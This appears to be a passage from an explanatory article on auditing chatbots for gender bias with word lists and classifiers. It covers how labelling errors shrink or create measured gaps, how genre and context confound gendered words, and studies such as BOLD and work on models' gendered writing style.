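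The table applies the formula to Sap and colleagues' accuracy figures. The last column shows how many more people an auditor would need to detect the gap than with perfect labels. This number grows with the square of the shrinkage, because the gap gets smaller while the random variation between people stays about the same.

| Messages per user | Accuracy | A 10-point gap appears as | People needed |
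|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9% | 8.4 points | 1.4 times as many |
| 100 | 90.1% | 8.0 points | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 79.6% | 5.9 points | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 63.5% | 2.7 points | 14 times |
| 1 | 55.4% | 1.1 points | 86 times |

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) traces this shrinkage to a 1973 result by Aigner. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives it for racial gaps and shows that it remains when a program assigns each person to their most likely group, even if the program uses the exact probability that the person belongs to each group.

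An auditor can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by 2*a* − 1, but *a* must be the accuracy on the texts being audited. An auditor who measured a gap of 2.7 points on short messages and used the published accuracy of 91.9% would estimate a true gap of 3.2 points instead of the correct 10.

The formula also needs adjusting when a tool makes more mistakes with one gender. The multiplier is then the share of "female" labels that are right, plus the share of "male" labels that are right, minus 1. For example, uClassify correctly labelled 95% of women's Reddit comments and 13% of men's. With equal numbers of comments from women and men, 52% of its "female" labels and 72% of its "male" labels would be right. A real gap of 10 points would then appear as 2.4 points. Using the tool's average accuracy of 54% in the unadjusted formula would wrongly give 0.8 points.

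In audits of language models, errors are likely to be uneven across genders. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* found that classifiers leaned towards "male" after a language model had rewritten a text. Using a language model to assign the labels may not help, since *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often inferred demographic traits from neutral questions, typically choosing the socially dominant group.

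### How errors create a gap

So far we have assumed that the list's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's answers. That assumption fails if the chatbot reacts to the same words that the list counts. Van Koevering and Field designed their experiment to detect this kind of reaction.

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men each send a request, and that 400 of each hedge. The chatbot gives complete answers to 50% of hedged requests and 80% of the others, whoever wrote them. Women and men therefore both get complete answers 68% of the time. The list counts hedges as strongly feminine, so it labels every hedged request "female" and relies on other words for the rest:

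| | Labelled "female" | Labelled "male" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 400 with a hedge, 150 without | 450 without |
| 1,000 men | 400 with a hedge, 50 without | 550 without |

The list correctly labels 55% of the women and 55% of the men. Requests labelled "female" get complete answers 56% of the time, and those labelled "male" 80% of the time. The auditor would find a 24-point gap that disadvantages women, although the chatbot treats real women and men equally well on average.

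With equal groups and equal accuracy, a more general formula covers this case:

measured gap = (*W* − *M*) + 2(1 − *a*) × (rate for men labelled "female" − rate for women labelled "male")

In the example, *W* − *M* is zero. The men labelled "female" get complete answers 53.3% of the time and the women labelled "male" get them 80% of the time, so the measured gap is 2 × 0.45 × (53.3 − 80), or −24 points. If the mislabelled people got complete answers at the same rate as everyone else of their gender, the formula would reduce to the earlier one.

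In the most extreme case, the chatbot's answer depends only on whether the score is above or below zero. The true gap is then only 2*a* − 1 times the measured gap. At 55.4% accuracy, a measured gap of 10 points would mean a true gap of 1.1 points. An auditor who assumed unrelated errors and divided by 2*a* − 1 would instead report a gap of 93 points. The auditor cannot tell from the measured gap alone which correction applies.

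Collecting more data doesn't solve this. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but leaves the bias in place, so the wrong answer looks more certain. *Who Is the Regression About?* examines LinkedIn data labelled by a language model and finds that the model tended to miss better-paid members of the group under study, which accounted for all of the bias in the estimated effect. Related errors can make a gap look too large or too small, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), which studies gaps in mortgage data, derives conditions for each.

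Leaving out uncertain cases can introduce another bias. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines language models that assign people to demographic groups by name. Claude Haiku labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. If people with ambiguous names have different outcomes from everyone else, a comparison that leaves them out will be biased even when every label is correct. An auditor who discards texts with scores near zero could introduce the same kind of bias. Many of these texts would be short requests with few listed words, and a chatbot may well answer short requests differently from long ones.

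### Large collections and single prompts

A word list that barely predicts the gender of a single message's writer can still detect a difference between large collections. Suppose women wrote 60% of the messages in one collection and 40% in another, with 10,000 messages in each. A list that is 55.4% accurate for both genders would label as "female" about 51.1% of the first collection and 48.9% of the second. The difference is 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4, so the auditor could tell that women wrote more of the first. But for any single message from a balanced group, a "female" label raises the chance that a woman wrote it only from 50% to 55.4%. A company that adapted its chatbot's replies to such labels would misjudge the gender of about 45% of its users.

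This works because chance errors largely cancel out over thousands of messages, although errors with a common cause, such as a difference in topic between the collections, remain.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) similarly argues, partly on ethical grounds, that researchers should use inferred gender only for group measurements, which depend less on any one guess and leave room for uncertainty about individuals. It also cites evidence that keeping continuous scores instead of turning them into two labels can reduce bias.

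An auditor using Sap and colleagues' lexicon would first need labelled texts to convert its scores into probabilities. Even then, continuous scores would not remove the gap in the hedging example, because hedges raise a request's score and also lower its chance of a complete answer.

The most useful safeguard is a sample of the audited requests for which users have stated their gender. The auditor can use it to check how accurate the word list is for women and for men, and whether the people it mislabels get different answers from the rest. The auditor can also compare women and men directly, and if the sample is large enough to give a clear result, there is little reason to use the list.

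## When word use can and cannot stand in for gender

A word works as a proxy for gender only if several assumptions hold:

- Women and men use the word at different rates in the population the auditor is studying, not just in the population that supplied the weights.
- No confounder, such as genre or occupation, produces the difference.
- The difference stays the same over time and from one setting to another.
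- The word means the same thing whoever uses it.
- The model responds to the word, not to something that tends to come with it.

### A marker in one population may fail in another

Bamman and colleagues found that pronouns on Twitter were generally associated with female authors, as was the spelling "u" for "you". But in a sample of blog entries from 2005, men used "you" more than women did. An auditor who applied the Twitter result to those blogs would wrongly treat "you" as a sign of a female author.

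Two samples from the same site can also give different results. In a 2010 study of 1,000 Twitter users, the only words strongly associated with men were "yeah" and "yea". Bamman and colleagues found that most words of agreement, including "yes" and "okay", were associated with women, with "yessir" as an exception. The earlier researchers relied on sororities and fraternities to find users, which may explain part of the difference.

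Some disagreements come from the method instead. Men use "the" more than women in several large corpora, yet Bamman and colleagues found no articles among their gender markers. Their test compared the shares of women and men who used each word at least once. Nearly everyone who tweets in English for six months uses "the", so the test could not have detected men using it more often.

### Genre as a confounder

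In the early 2000s, many blogs were personal diaries, while others, known as filters, commented on politics and other outside events. Women wrote more of the diaries, and men wrote almost all of the filters. In *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, Herring and Paolillo (2006) asked whether women and men still wrote differently within each genre.

The researchers collected 127 entries from 44 blogs, with roughly equal numbers of diary and filter entries by women and by men. Filter entries by women were so scarce that they had to add 20 blogs from a second sample. They then counted words that Argamon, Koppel and colleagues had linked to women (personal pronouns) and to men ("the", "a", "its", numbers and similar words).

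Neither group of words differed significantly between women and men overall, but both differed between diaries and filters. In a man's diary entry about how little he had slept, about 9% of the words were supposedly female and 6% supposedly male. In a woman's entry about the Iraq war, the figures were 3% and 10%. A few words did differ by gender within the genres. As the researchers had predicted, women used "we" and "he" more and men used more numbers. Contrary to their predictions, men used "you" more and women used more quantifiers (words like "many").

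Genre can produce a gap between women and men even if they write identically within each genre:

gap = (share of women's entries that are diaries − share of men's) × (pronoun rate in diaries − pronoun rate in filters)

If 70% of women's blog entries and 30% of men's are diaries, the rest are filters, and diaries have 12 pronouns per 100 words while filters have 6, then women's entries average 2.4 more pronouns per 100 words (0.4 × 6). A word list trained on these invented blogs would give pronouns a feminine weight, but that weight would not help identify the gender of people writing cover letters, because they all write in the same genre.

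Genre probably explains much of the gender difference in pronouns and articles, but Herring and Paolillo's blog study can't show that it explains all of it. Bamman and colleagues slightly overstate the study's result when they say that gender differences disappeared after the researchers controlled for genre. Herring and Paolillo balanced the genres from the start, so they never measured the gap in an ordinary mix of blogs, and the differences that "disappeared" are those found in earlier research. With only 44 blogs, a few unusual writers could also hide a small difference. Kedrick and colleagues still found a tiny difference when they compared scientific abstracts matched by field and year.

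Herring and Paolillo also tested the Gender Genie, a website that guessed an author's gender by adding up weighted counts of common words. It guessed gender correctly for 45.5% of 66 entries. When they treated its "female" and "male" answers as guesses of "diary" and "filter", it was right 61% of the time. Both figures have a margin of error of about 12 points, so neither is clearly different from random guessing.

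### Changes over time and between settings

The associations of "dude" have changed several times. Kiesling's *Dude* (2004) draws on earlier research to trace it from a word for old rags to a nineteenth-century term for a sharp dresser. In the 1930s and 1940s, Mexican American and African American men known for their flashy clothes began to call each other "dude". In KUOW's *Dude, the history behind the word dude is wild*, Kiesling says that other people had probably first used the word to insult these men, who then made it a sign of solidarity. It later spread to young white men, especially in the 1980s, and then increasingly to women. A weight for "dude" based on text from one period could mislead an auditor studying text from another.

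A person's word use can also change within a day. Herring and Paolillo cite an experiment in which students wrote about either emotional matters or politics, and the topic affected their use of gender-associated features more than anything else did. They also cite Herring's earlier finding that women on mostly male academic mailing lists tended to use more of the features associated with men, while men on mostly female lists tended to use more of those associated with women.

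Hedges and tag questions probably also vary with the topic and the listener, as the review *Tentative Language Is Kind of Complicated, Isn't It?* (2018) concludes. The listeners in such studies don't closely resemble a chatbot, so it is hard to predict which of these habits people keep when they type a request to one.

### What a word points to

The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs argued in the early 1990s that "few features of language directly and exclusively index gender", where "index" means "point to". Mary Bucholtz explains the argument in a chapter of *Stance* (Jaffe, 2009). In Ochs's account, a word or phrase first points to a stance, which is the attitude a speaker takes at that moment, such as uncertainty or friendliness. People then associate the stance with a kind of person. Eventually they stop noticing the intermediate step, and the word itself seems masculine or feminine.

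For a hedge, the steps are:

1. "Maybe we could move the meeting" makes the speaker sound tentative.
2. Listeners believe that women are more tentative than men.
3. "Maybe" comes to sound feminine.

A style of language can be associated with a much narrower group than "women". Bucholtz gives the examples of middle-class mothers who focus on their children and rebellious teenage girls, and adds that a single feature is usually not enough to identify such a style.

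"Dude" shows why the middle step matters. Kiesling argues that it expresses "cool solidarity", a casual friendliness that keeps some distance. This suits young men who want to be close to other men without seeming intimate, so the word sounds masculine. But anyone can want to sound friendly and casual. Students in two classes at the University of Pittsburgh each wrote down the first 20 uses they heard over three days, which gave Kiesling 519 examples. Most came from young men talking to men, but the next most common combination was women talking to women.

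Only 1 of the 82 examples of "dude" between women was a simple greeting, compared with 25 of the 329 between men. Women more often said it to sympathise or to soften a criticism or an order, as in "Dude, turn signal!" The students recorded what they happened to overhear, so the totals depend partly on who they spent time with and can't show how much more often an average man says "dude" than an average woman.

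In a separate survey, people said they would rarely use "dude" with a parent, a boss or a professor. Whether someone says it to a chatbot may therefore depend on whether they treat the chatbot as a friend or as an expert. An auditor who counted the word would measure that attitude at least as much as gender.

In 2008, the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert extended the idea by arguing that a form has a field of related meanings, which she called an indexical field, and that context determines which of them a listener hears. Bamman and colleagues cite her example of pronouncing "-ing" as "-in'", which can make "I'm workin' on it" sound relaxed, uneducated, unpretentious or inarticulate. A hedge's field might include "polite", "unsure", "careful" and "evasive". The word "may" sounds careful in a medical paper that says "The drug may reduce pain", but evasive in "I may have paid the invoice".

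This makes it risky to assume that a marker means the same thing in every group. Bucholtz studied the Mexican Spanish word "güey", often translated as "dude". It originally meant "ox" and can be an insult, and a teacher at a Californian high school banned it from her classroom. Bucholtz counted 347 uses in about an hour among three Mexican immigrant boys on a school trip, and most were friendly. Someone who gave "güey" the same weight as "dude" would miss the difference between its use as an insult and as a greeting.

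Groups within one school can differ as well. Bamman and colleagues describe research by Eckert and Sally McConnell-Ginet on American teenagers who called themselves "jocks" if they were involved in school life and "burnouts" if they rejected it. Boys generally used less standard English than girls, but a group of burnout girls used the least standard English. A list that treated non-standard forms as masculine would therefore misclassify these girls, even though it matched the average pattern.

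### Clusters of Twitter users

Bamman and colleagues looked for such groups on a much larger scale, among 14,464 US Twitter users who posted about 9.2 million tweets in the first half of 2011. Each user had between 4 and 100 friends, and two people counted as friends if each had publicly addressed the other, at least two weeks apart.

In one study, a classifier predicted gender with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing "male". Women in the study used emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg" about 40% more often than men. Men swore more and mentioned names, such as those of athletes and companies, about 30% more often.

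The researchers then had a program sort users into 20 clusters by their word use, without using gender. The program began with random groups, then repeatedly calculated each group's average word counts and moved every user to the group with the most similar counts. For this analysis, the researchers removed some men at random to leave equal numbers of women and men.

Seventeen clusters had at least 100 members, and 14 of those were at least 60% female or 60% male. The clusters were therefore clearly related to gender, even though the program had no information about it. But several clusters reversed the overall pattern. The table gives rates per 100 words for six of them. "Non-standard" combines emoticons, abbreviations, slang and unusual spellings.

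| Group | Women | Non-standard | Names | Swear words | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 7.8 | 1.9 | 0.47 | |
| All men | 0% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.69 | |
| Bloggers and recipes | 90% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 0.14 | "hubs", "recipe" |
| Television and film | 63% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.52 | "#americanidol", "totes" |
| African American English, mostly women | 60% | 15.2 | 2.0 | 0.65 | "finna", "cuzzo" |
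| African American English, mostly men | 26% | 17.1 | 2.0 | 2.32 | "finna", "wyd" |
| Software | 15% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.34 | "api", "developer" |
| Sports | 11% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.36 | "nhl", "inning" |

Women used more non-standard forms than men overall, but members of the cluster with the highest share of women used fewer than the average man. Members of the mostly male software and sports clusters swore less than the average woman. Bamman and colleagues suggest that people in the software cluster were tweeting about work, where swearing is unwelcome. If so, their occupation made these men look less masculine when judged by swearing, one of the most reliable markers.

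Subject matter also seems to explain why men mention more names, since tweeting about a topic like ice hockey involves naming players. The women in the sports, politics and technology clusters mentioned names about as often as the men there, and more often than men in general.

The clusters also seem to differ by age and race. The researchers thought members of the blogging cluster might be older because they used "hubs", short for "husband". They recognised "finna", a form of "fixing to", as African American English, and earlier research had linked some other abbreviations to areas with large Black populations. The researchers had no record of anyone's age or race, so these descriptions are educated guesses.

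Even so, they point to a serious problem for audits. The mostly male cluster with features of African American English used more than twice as many non-standard forms as the average woman. A list that counts such forms as feminine would push these men's scores towards "female". If a chatbot gave them worse answers because of their dialect, the auditor could mistake racial bias for bias against women.

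No cluster was entirely female or male. The female-dominated clusters contained 1,242 men and the male-dominated ones 1,052 women, together about a fifth of the people in those clusters. Bamman and colleagues argue against treating these people as noise, and the users' friendships support this. On average, 58% of a woman's friends were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing the classifier scored as most feminine and 40% for the tenth it scored as least feminine. On average, 67% of a man's friends were men, rising to 78% for those with the most masculine writing and falling to 49% for those with the least.

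Women whose writing was more feminine tended to have more female friends. The correlation was 0.38, so each accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The equivalent correlation for men was 0.33. People may adapt their writing to their friends, or shared interests may shape both their friendships and their vocabulary. Mistakes in the name-based gender labels could add a little to the link, since a mislabelled woman would appear as a man who wrote like a woman and had many female friends. But ambiguous names were rare in the sample, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

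### Why averages can still be useful

Women and men still differ on average in the words they use. Bamman and colleagues accept these differences, and their own classifier depends on them. An auditor can therefore learn something about women as a group from a marker that many women don't use.

Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which accounting for differences in how social groups write improved programs that predict words, detect cyberbullying and recognise opinions in text.

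A confounder such as genre doesn't always invalidate an audit. Herring and Paolillo point out that women's and men's blogs will often differ in practice because women and men are unevenly divided among genres. If a search engine ranked diary-like writing lower, it would push more women than men down the results, even if female and male diarists wrote identically. The effect on women would be real, but an auditor could not expect to find it on a site where everyone writes in the same genre.

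A model can also work less well on one style of writing even when it has no information about the writer. Nguyen and colleagues describe programs that label the nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in a text. When researchers trained these programs on standard collections, such as articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the programs worked better on texts by older people, because the training texts were more like older people's writing.

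### Three claims an audit might make

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot gives worse answers to hedged requests. The auditor might conclude that the model treats this style worse, that this burdens women more than men, or that the model infers gender from the hedges. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

To show that **the model treats the style worse**, the auditor needs matched versions of many kinds of request that differ only in their hedges. Each version needs several answers because a model's answers vary by chance. The auditor also needs to rule out other effects of rewording. For example, adding "if it's not too much trouble" makes a request longer as well as more tentative, so a third version with an equally long but neutral addition, such as "for the trip mentioned above", would help to separate the two effects. This evidence would support the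 claim even if women and men hedge equally often.

To show that **the difference burdens women more**, the auditor also needs to know how often women and men hedge when they use this chatbot for these tasks. Figures from conversations or Facebook posts are a poor substitute. If hedging lowers the quality of an answer equally for everyone, then:

extra burden on women = (share of women's requests with a hedge − share of men's) × loss of quality per hedged request

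In a hypothetical case, 30% of women's requests and 25% of men's contain a hedge, and a hedge lowers the chance of a complete answer by 15 percentage points. Hedging would then lower women's average chance of a complete answer by 0.75 points more than men's (0.05 × 15). The loss for each person who hedges would be 20 times as large. The unfairness to people who hedge would therefore be a bigger problem than the gap between women and men, and a headline about gender would hide it.

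This claim holds whatever the reason women hedge more. If, for example, more women hold junior jobs and junior employees hedge more, women would still get worse answers. The reason matters if the auditor wants to apply the result to another company, where women and men may hold different jobs. The formula would need separate losses for women and men if the effect of the same hedge on the chatbot's answers depended on other information about the user.

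To show that the model infers gender, an auditor has to show that a hedge in the request changes the answer by changing what the model assumes about the user's gender. Asking the model who wrote the request isn't enough. If it answers "a woman," that shows it can guess when asked, but not that it guessed while writing a cover letter or that the guess affected the letter.

One possible test is to state the user's gender in both versions of the request. Once the request says that the user is a man, a hedge adds little information about gender, so any effect that depends on a guess should mostly disappear. A drop in the loss from 15 points to 2 would support the claim. If the loss falls only to 14, the model is probably reacting to the hedge itself, perhaps because it treats hedging as a sign that the user is less certain about what they want. The test is imperfect because stating the user's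 gender may make the model answer more carefully. For more direct evidence, researchers with access to the model's internal workings could look for a representation of the user's gender, alter it without changing the request, and see whether the answer changes.

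## Auditing the texts that models write

An auditor can also ignore the user and study only what a model writes. Because a language model has no gender, a score for its writing is meaningful only when compared with scores for other writing.

### How to score a model's writing

An audit of a chatbot's emails might go like this:

1. Choose about 200 requests that resemble real ones, cover a range of subjects and don't mention anyone's gender.
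2. Have the model answer each request ten times.
3. Score every answer with a word list made from texts by women and men.
4. Ask equal numbers of women and men to answer the same requests, and score their emails in the same way.
5. Repeat the scoring with another word list and see whether the conclusion survives.

Ten emails about the same broken boiler share much of their vocabulary, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. The auditor should average the scores for each request before comparing the model with people:

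difference = average over all requests of (model's average score − people's average score)

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of requests)

Suppose negative scores are masculine, the model's texts score 0.06 lower than people's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 200 requests, the margin of error is about 0.04, so the average difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

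Having emails by both women and men helps to show how large the difference is:

position = (model's average − men's average) ÷ (women's average − men's average)

A position of 0 means that the model scores like the men, and 1 means that it scores like the women. If the women average 0.20, the men −0.20 and the model −0.10, its position is 0.25. If the model instead averages −0.50, its position is −0.75, further from the women than the men are. The model probably scores this low because it uses longer words and fewer pronouns than people do in ordinary emails, and the list counts that formality as masculine, so it would be a mistake to call the model more masculine than men.

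### BOLD and the people in a text

*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), one of the best-known early audits, measured whom a model wrote about rather than whose style it wrote in. It took the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences, had language models finish them, and compared their endings with Wikipedia's. It measured "gender polarity" for the 10,195 openings about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered".

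A simple measure compares how many times a text uses words such as "he", "his" and "man" with how many times it uses words such as "she", "her" and "woman". It labels the text male if there are more masculine words, female if there are more feminine words, and neutral if there are none of either.

Two other measures use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a gender direction, **g**. The polarity of a word with vector **w** is:

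*b* = (**w** · **g**) ÷ (|**w**| × |**g**|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It approaches 1 for words close to "she" and −1 for words close to "he". Most words are near zero and would swamp a plain average, so Dhamala and colleagues gave more influence to strongly gendered words:

Gender-Wavg = sum of (sign of *b* × *b*²) ÷ sum of |*b*|

Gender-Max = the value of *b* that is furthest from zero

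A text counts as female with a score of 0.25 or above and male with a score of −0.25 or below. If a text's four words have polarities of 0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, their plain average is 0.1, which would be neutral, but Gender-Wavg is 0.3 and Gender-Max is 0.5, so the text counts as female on both measures.

One model continued a sentence about pioneers of security engineering with "in Europe, he was one of the first", and the text counted as male. The result reflects the gender the model gives to engineers and would be the same in any style of prose.

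The measures agree fairly well with human judgments. Crowd workers judged whether 1,020 of the texts conveyed a male, female or neutral gender. Gender-Max matched the majority judgment 91% of the time, and the simple word count matched it 85% of the time.

Whether a model appears to lean male or female can depend on the baseline. Across groups of professions, Wikipedia had an average of 2.29 male texts for every female one, compared with 3.18 for GPT-2 and 1.25 for BERT. All three lean male relative to equal numbers, but BERT leans female relative to Wikipedia. Dhamala and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, since its authors are a skewed group and its text has biases of its own.

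BERT and GPT-2 are now mainly of historical interest, and an audit of a current chatbot would prompt it with requests instead of unfinished sentences. The BOLD benchmark is still in use, though. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) plots gender polarity for BOLD's texts about race, religion and political ideology.

### When another word list gives another answer

Researchers often reuse word lists from earlier papers without testing them. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the lists that researchers had used to define groups such as "women" when measuring bias in text. Using three collections of English text, they showed that the choice of words can change the measured bias. They argued that researchers should document and evaluate their lists before using them.

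As an example, the table uses BOLD's results to show how many of the same 3,009 texts about arts and entertainment each measure labeled male or female.

| Measure | BERT: male | BERT: female | GPT-2: male | GPT-2: female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-Max | 133 | 153 | 338 | 156 |
| Gender-Wavg | 122 | 104 | 289 | 139 |
| Simple word count | 104 | 68 | 276 | 125 |

An auditor of BERT who used Gender-Max would report slightly more female texts than male, while one who used the word count would report about 50% more male texts than female. The first difference is small enough to be chance, but the second probably isn't. GPT-2 wrote about twice as many male texts as female by all three measures, so an auditor can be much more confident that its texts skew male.

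Ratios are especially unstable when the counts are small. For Wikipedia's sentences about science and technology, the ratio of male to female texts was 6.6 with Gender-Max and 12.8 with Gender-Wavg. The number of male texts hardly changed, from 66 to 64, but the number of female texts fell from 10 to 5.

An auditor using a word list made from texts by women and men could compare weights learned from Facebook with weights learned from blogs, or remove the obvious topic words. Removing one word at a time and recalculating the result also helps. If a chatbot's text no longer scores as masculine without "government", the original result depended on that word.

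### Choosing sentences without gendered words

Word associations can also help an auditor choose test sentences. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, wanted sentences in which nothing suggested a woman or a man except the pronoun. They counted how often each word appeared near "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Their score compares two values of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

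PMI(word, pronoun) = log[P(word and pronoun together) ÷ (P(word) × P(pronoun))]

δ(word) = PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he")

A positive δ means the word is associated with "she". The researchers kept a sentence only if every word's δ was within a set distance of zero. A limit of 0.65 removed about three quarters of WinoBias, a benchmark about occupational stereotypes, so they also had ChatGPT write new sentences around 500 nearly gender-neutral words.

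The researchers then tested 28 models on pairs of sentences such as "We appreciate that she's here" and "We appreciate that he's here". A model passed on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Models passed on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. For the pair above, 22 of the 28 models gave the "he" sentence a higher probability.

Some of these failures may occur because "he" is more common than "she" in the training text. PMI divides by how common each pronoun is, so a word with a δ of zero can still appear near "he" more often than near "she". If "he" were twice as common as "she", a model that had learned the true frequencies would prefer "he" by a factor of two after a neutral word and fail the test. This can't explain a preference for "she", and it doesn't settle whether a model should reproduce the imbalance.

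The method dates from an earlier generation of models, such as Llama 2, but it is still a sensible way to clean a set of prompts. It removes words associated with *mentions* of women and men, so a word such as "maybe" could pass the filter even if women use it more often than men in their writing.

### Do rewritten texts sound more masculine?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* comes closer to measuring a model's own style, because its classifiers were trained on texts by women and men. All the gender labels came from 710 members of the US Congress, each represented by a sample of up to about 4,000 words from their speeches. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote the speeches under neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

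The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the original speeches. Some used word frequencies, some used embeddings, and one was a neural model for long documents. When they applied these classifiers to the rewritten speeches, the average F1 score for predicting gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would score 0.495, so rewriting removed about a third of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

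Rewriting also changed the classifiers' correct guesses from "female" to "male" more often than the reverse, with an effect size of *d* = 0.37. The researchers trained the classifiers many times from different random starting points, and this *d* measures the difference between the two kinds of change across those training runs. It therefore isn't comparable with the *d* for hedges or pronouns, which measures the difference between women and men. It also doesn't measure how many speeches changed label or how much more masculine a typical speech became.

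Some evidence suggests that the style really changed. GPT-3.5's rewrites of the speeches contained far fewer pronouns, with the average falling from 0.52 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 (lowest use) to 1 (highest use). Since women use more pronouns in most collections, the drop could easily push a classifier towards "male".

Rewriting made other markers more common. In the original speeches, women used more words about anxiety than men did, and rewriting raised the average for those words from about 0.25 to 0.39. Pronouns don't always decline either, since their average rose from 0.59 to 0.65 when GPT-3.5 rewrote Facebook posts. A model that makes political speeches less personal may not do the same to casual posts.

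The unfamiliar style of the text may also have affected the classifiers. They were trained only on original speeches, and a classifier can favour one answer when given a style absent from its training data. The study's other classifiers shifted even more, towards "Democrat" (*d* = 1.35) and towards older age groups (1.09). Language models may really write like older male Democrats, or polished prose in general may shift the classifiers in these directions.

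The researchers balanced the sample by sex, party and age group, but the speeches go back to the 1870s and no woman sat in Congress before 1917. If they didn't also balance it by period, the classifiers could have learned to label old-fashioned language as male.

The study gives good evidence that rewriting weakens clues to gender, but only weak evidence that models write in a masculine style. As a control, human editors could polish the same speeches. If the classifiers leaned towards "male" on those versions too, the cause would be editing in general. Researchers could also repeat the test on the study's Facebook posts, which the gender classifiers didn't use and which came from 2,691 people who stated their gender.

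### Messages to women and men

Auditors can test whether a model changes its style with the person it addresses without deciding what counts as a neutral style. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. Half asked for personal messages, such as one asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. The other half asked for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

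The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3, but left three out of the political half of the study because they refused too many of the requests. GPT-4o compared each pair of texts in 19 categories, such as "direct", "polite" and "affectionate", on a scale from −3 to 3. It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel out any bias toward the text shown first. The final score was the average of the two ratings, so a women's text rated 2 points more polite in one order and 1 point more polite in the other scored 1.5.

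All the models broadly wrote more affectionate, polite and relationship-focused texts for women, and more direct and task-focused texts for men. The judge had instructions to avoid calling two texts equal if it could find any difference, which may have enlarged small gaps. But that instruction alone wouldn't make the gaps run in a consistent direction, and human annotators who compared Llama 3.3's texts saw the same pattern.

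Pauli and colleagues also counted words in Llama 3.3's texts. In the personal messages, "dear" appeared 12 times for women and once for men, "wonderful" appeared 12 times for women and 3 times for men, and "bro" appeared 7 times for men and never for women. Some of the differences they list could easily be due to chance, such as those for "support" (23 for women, 15 for men) and "great" (49 for women, 64 for men). They chose the words with the largest gaps from the whole vocabulary and didn't test each one, so these counts are more useful as illustrations than as a word list.

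The gaps were larger in the political arguments. "Child" appeared 31 times for women and 4 times for men, "family" 62 and 32 times, "innovation" 2 and 27 times, and "freedom" 14 and 35 times. Many of these words reflect differences in argument as well as tone. Llama 3.3's arguments against a carbon tax discussed household budgets and single mothers when addressed to women, and job losses in male-dominated industries when addressed to men. The women's version would probably score as more feminine on a list based on author gender, but mostly because of its subject.

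The instructions encouraged the models to adapt to their audience by describing each as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", so a user who merely mentions a sister while asking for help with an email might get a smaller difference. But the instructions did not specify what would persuade women or men, and the models consistently used familiar stereotypes.

### What readers hear

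Readers can judge how masculine or feminine a text sounds without a word list. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked 1,060 American adults to do this in October 2026. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers gave the model one of seven instructions about how masculine or feminine its language should be, with no examples. Participants rated each chat on the same scale, from 0 for "very masculine" to 6 for "very feminine".

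| Instruction to the model | Position on the scale | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

Participants' ratings from 5,264 usable conversations varied with the instructions but stayed much closer to the middle of the scale. The models may have expressed the instructed traits only weakly, participants may have disagreed with each other, or some may not have wanted to call anyone "very feminine" after three minutes of chat.

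When instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine, the models averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. The margin of error is about 0.09, so this lean is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was 1.30, and the median was 3. The result also doesn't show how the models sound when nobody mentions gender, because the instruction itself may change how a model writes.

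Women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did under the middle instructions, though the evidence was borderline for the neutral instruction (*p* = 0.047). An audit with mostly male raters could therefore score the same chatbot as more feminine than an audit with mostly female raters would.

The subject of the chat also affected the ratings. The researchers randomly assigned sports, relationships, commuting or no topic. Under the masculine instructions, participants rated chats about sports as the most masculine and chats about relationships as the least, with the others in between. The differences mostly shrank as the instructions became more feminine. A model with the "very feminine" instruction reminded one participant of a husband or brother because of its knowledge of mixed martial arts, and the participant rated it slightly masculine. Another participant took football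 as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before.

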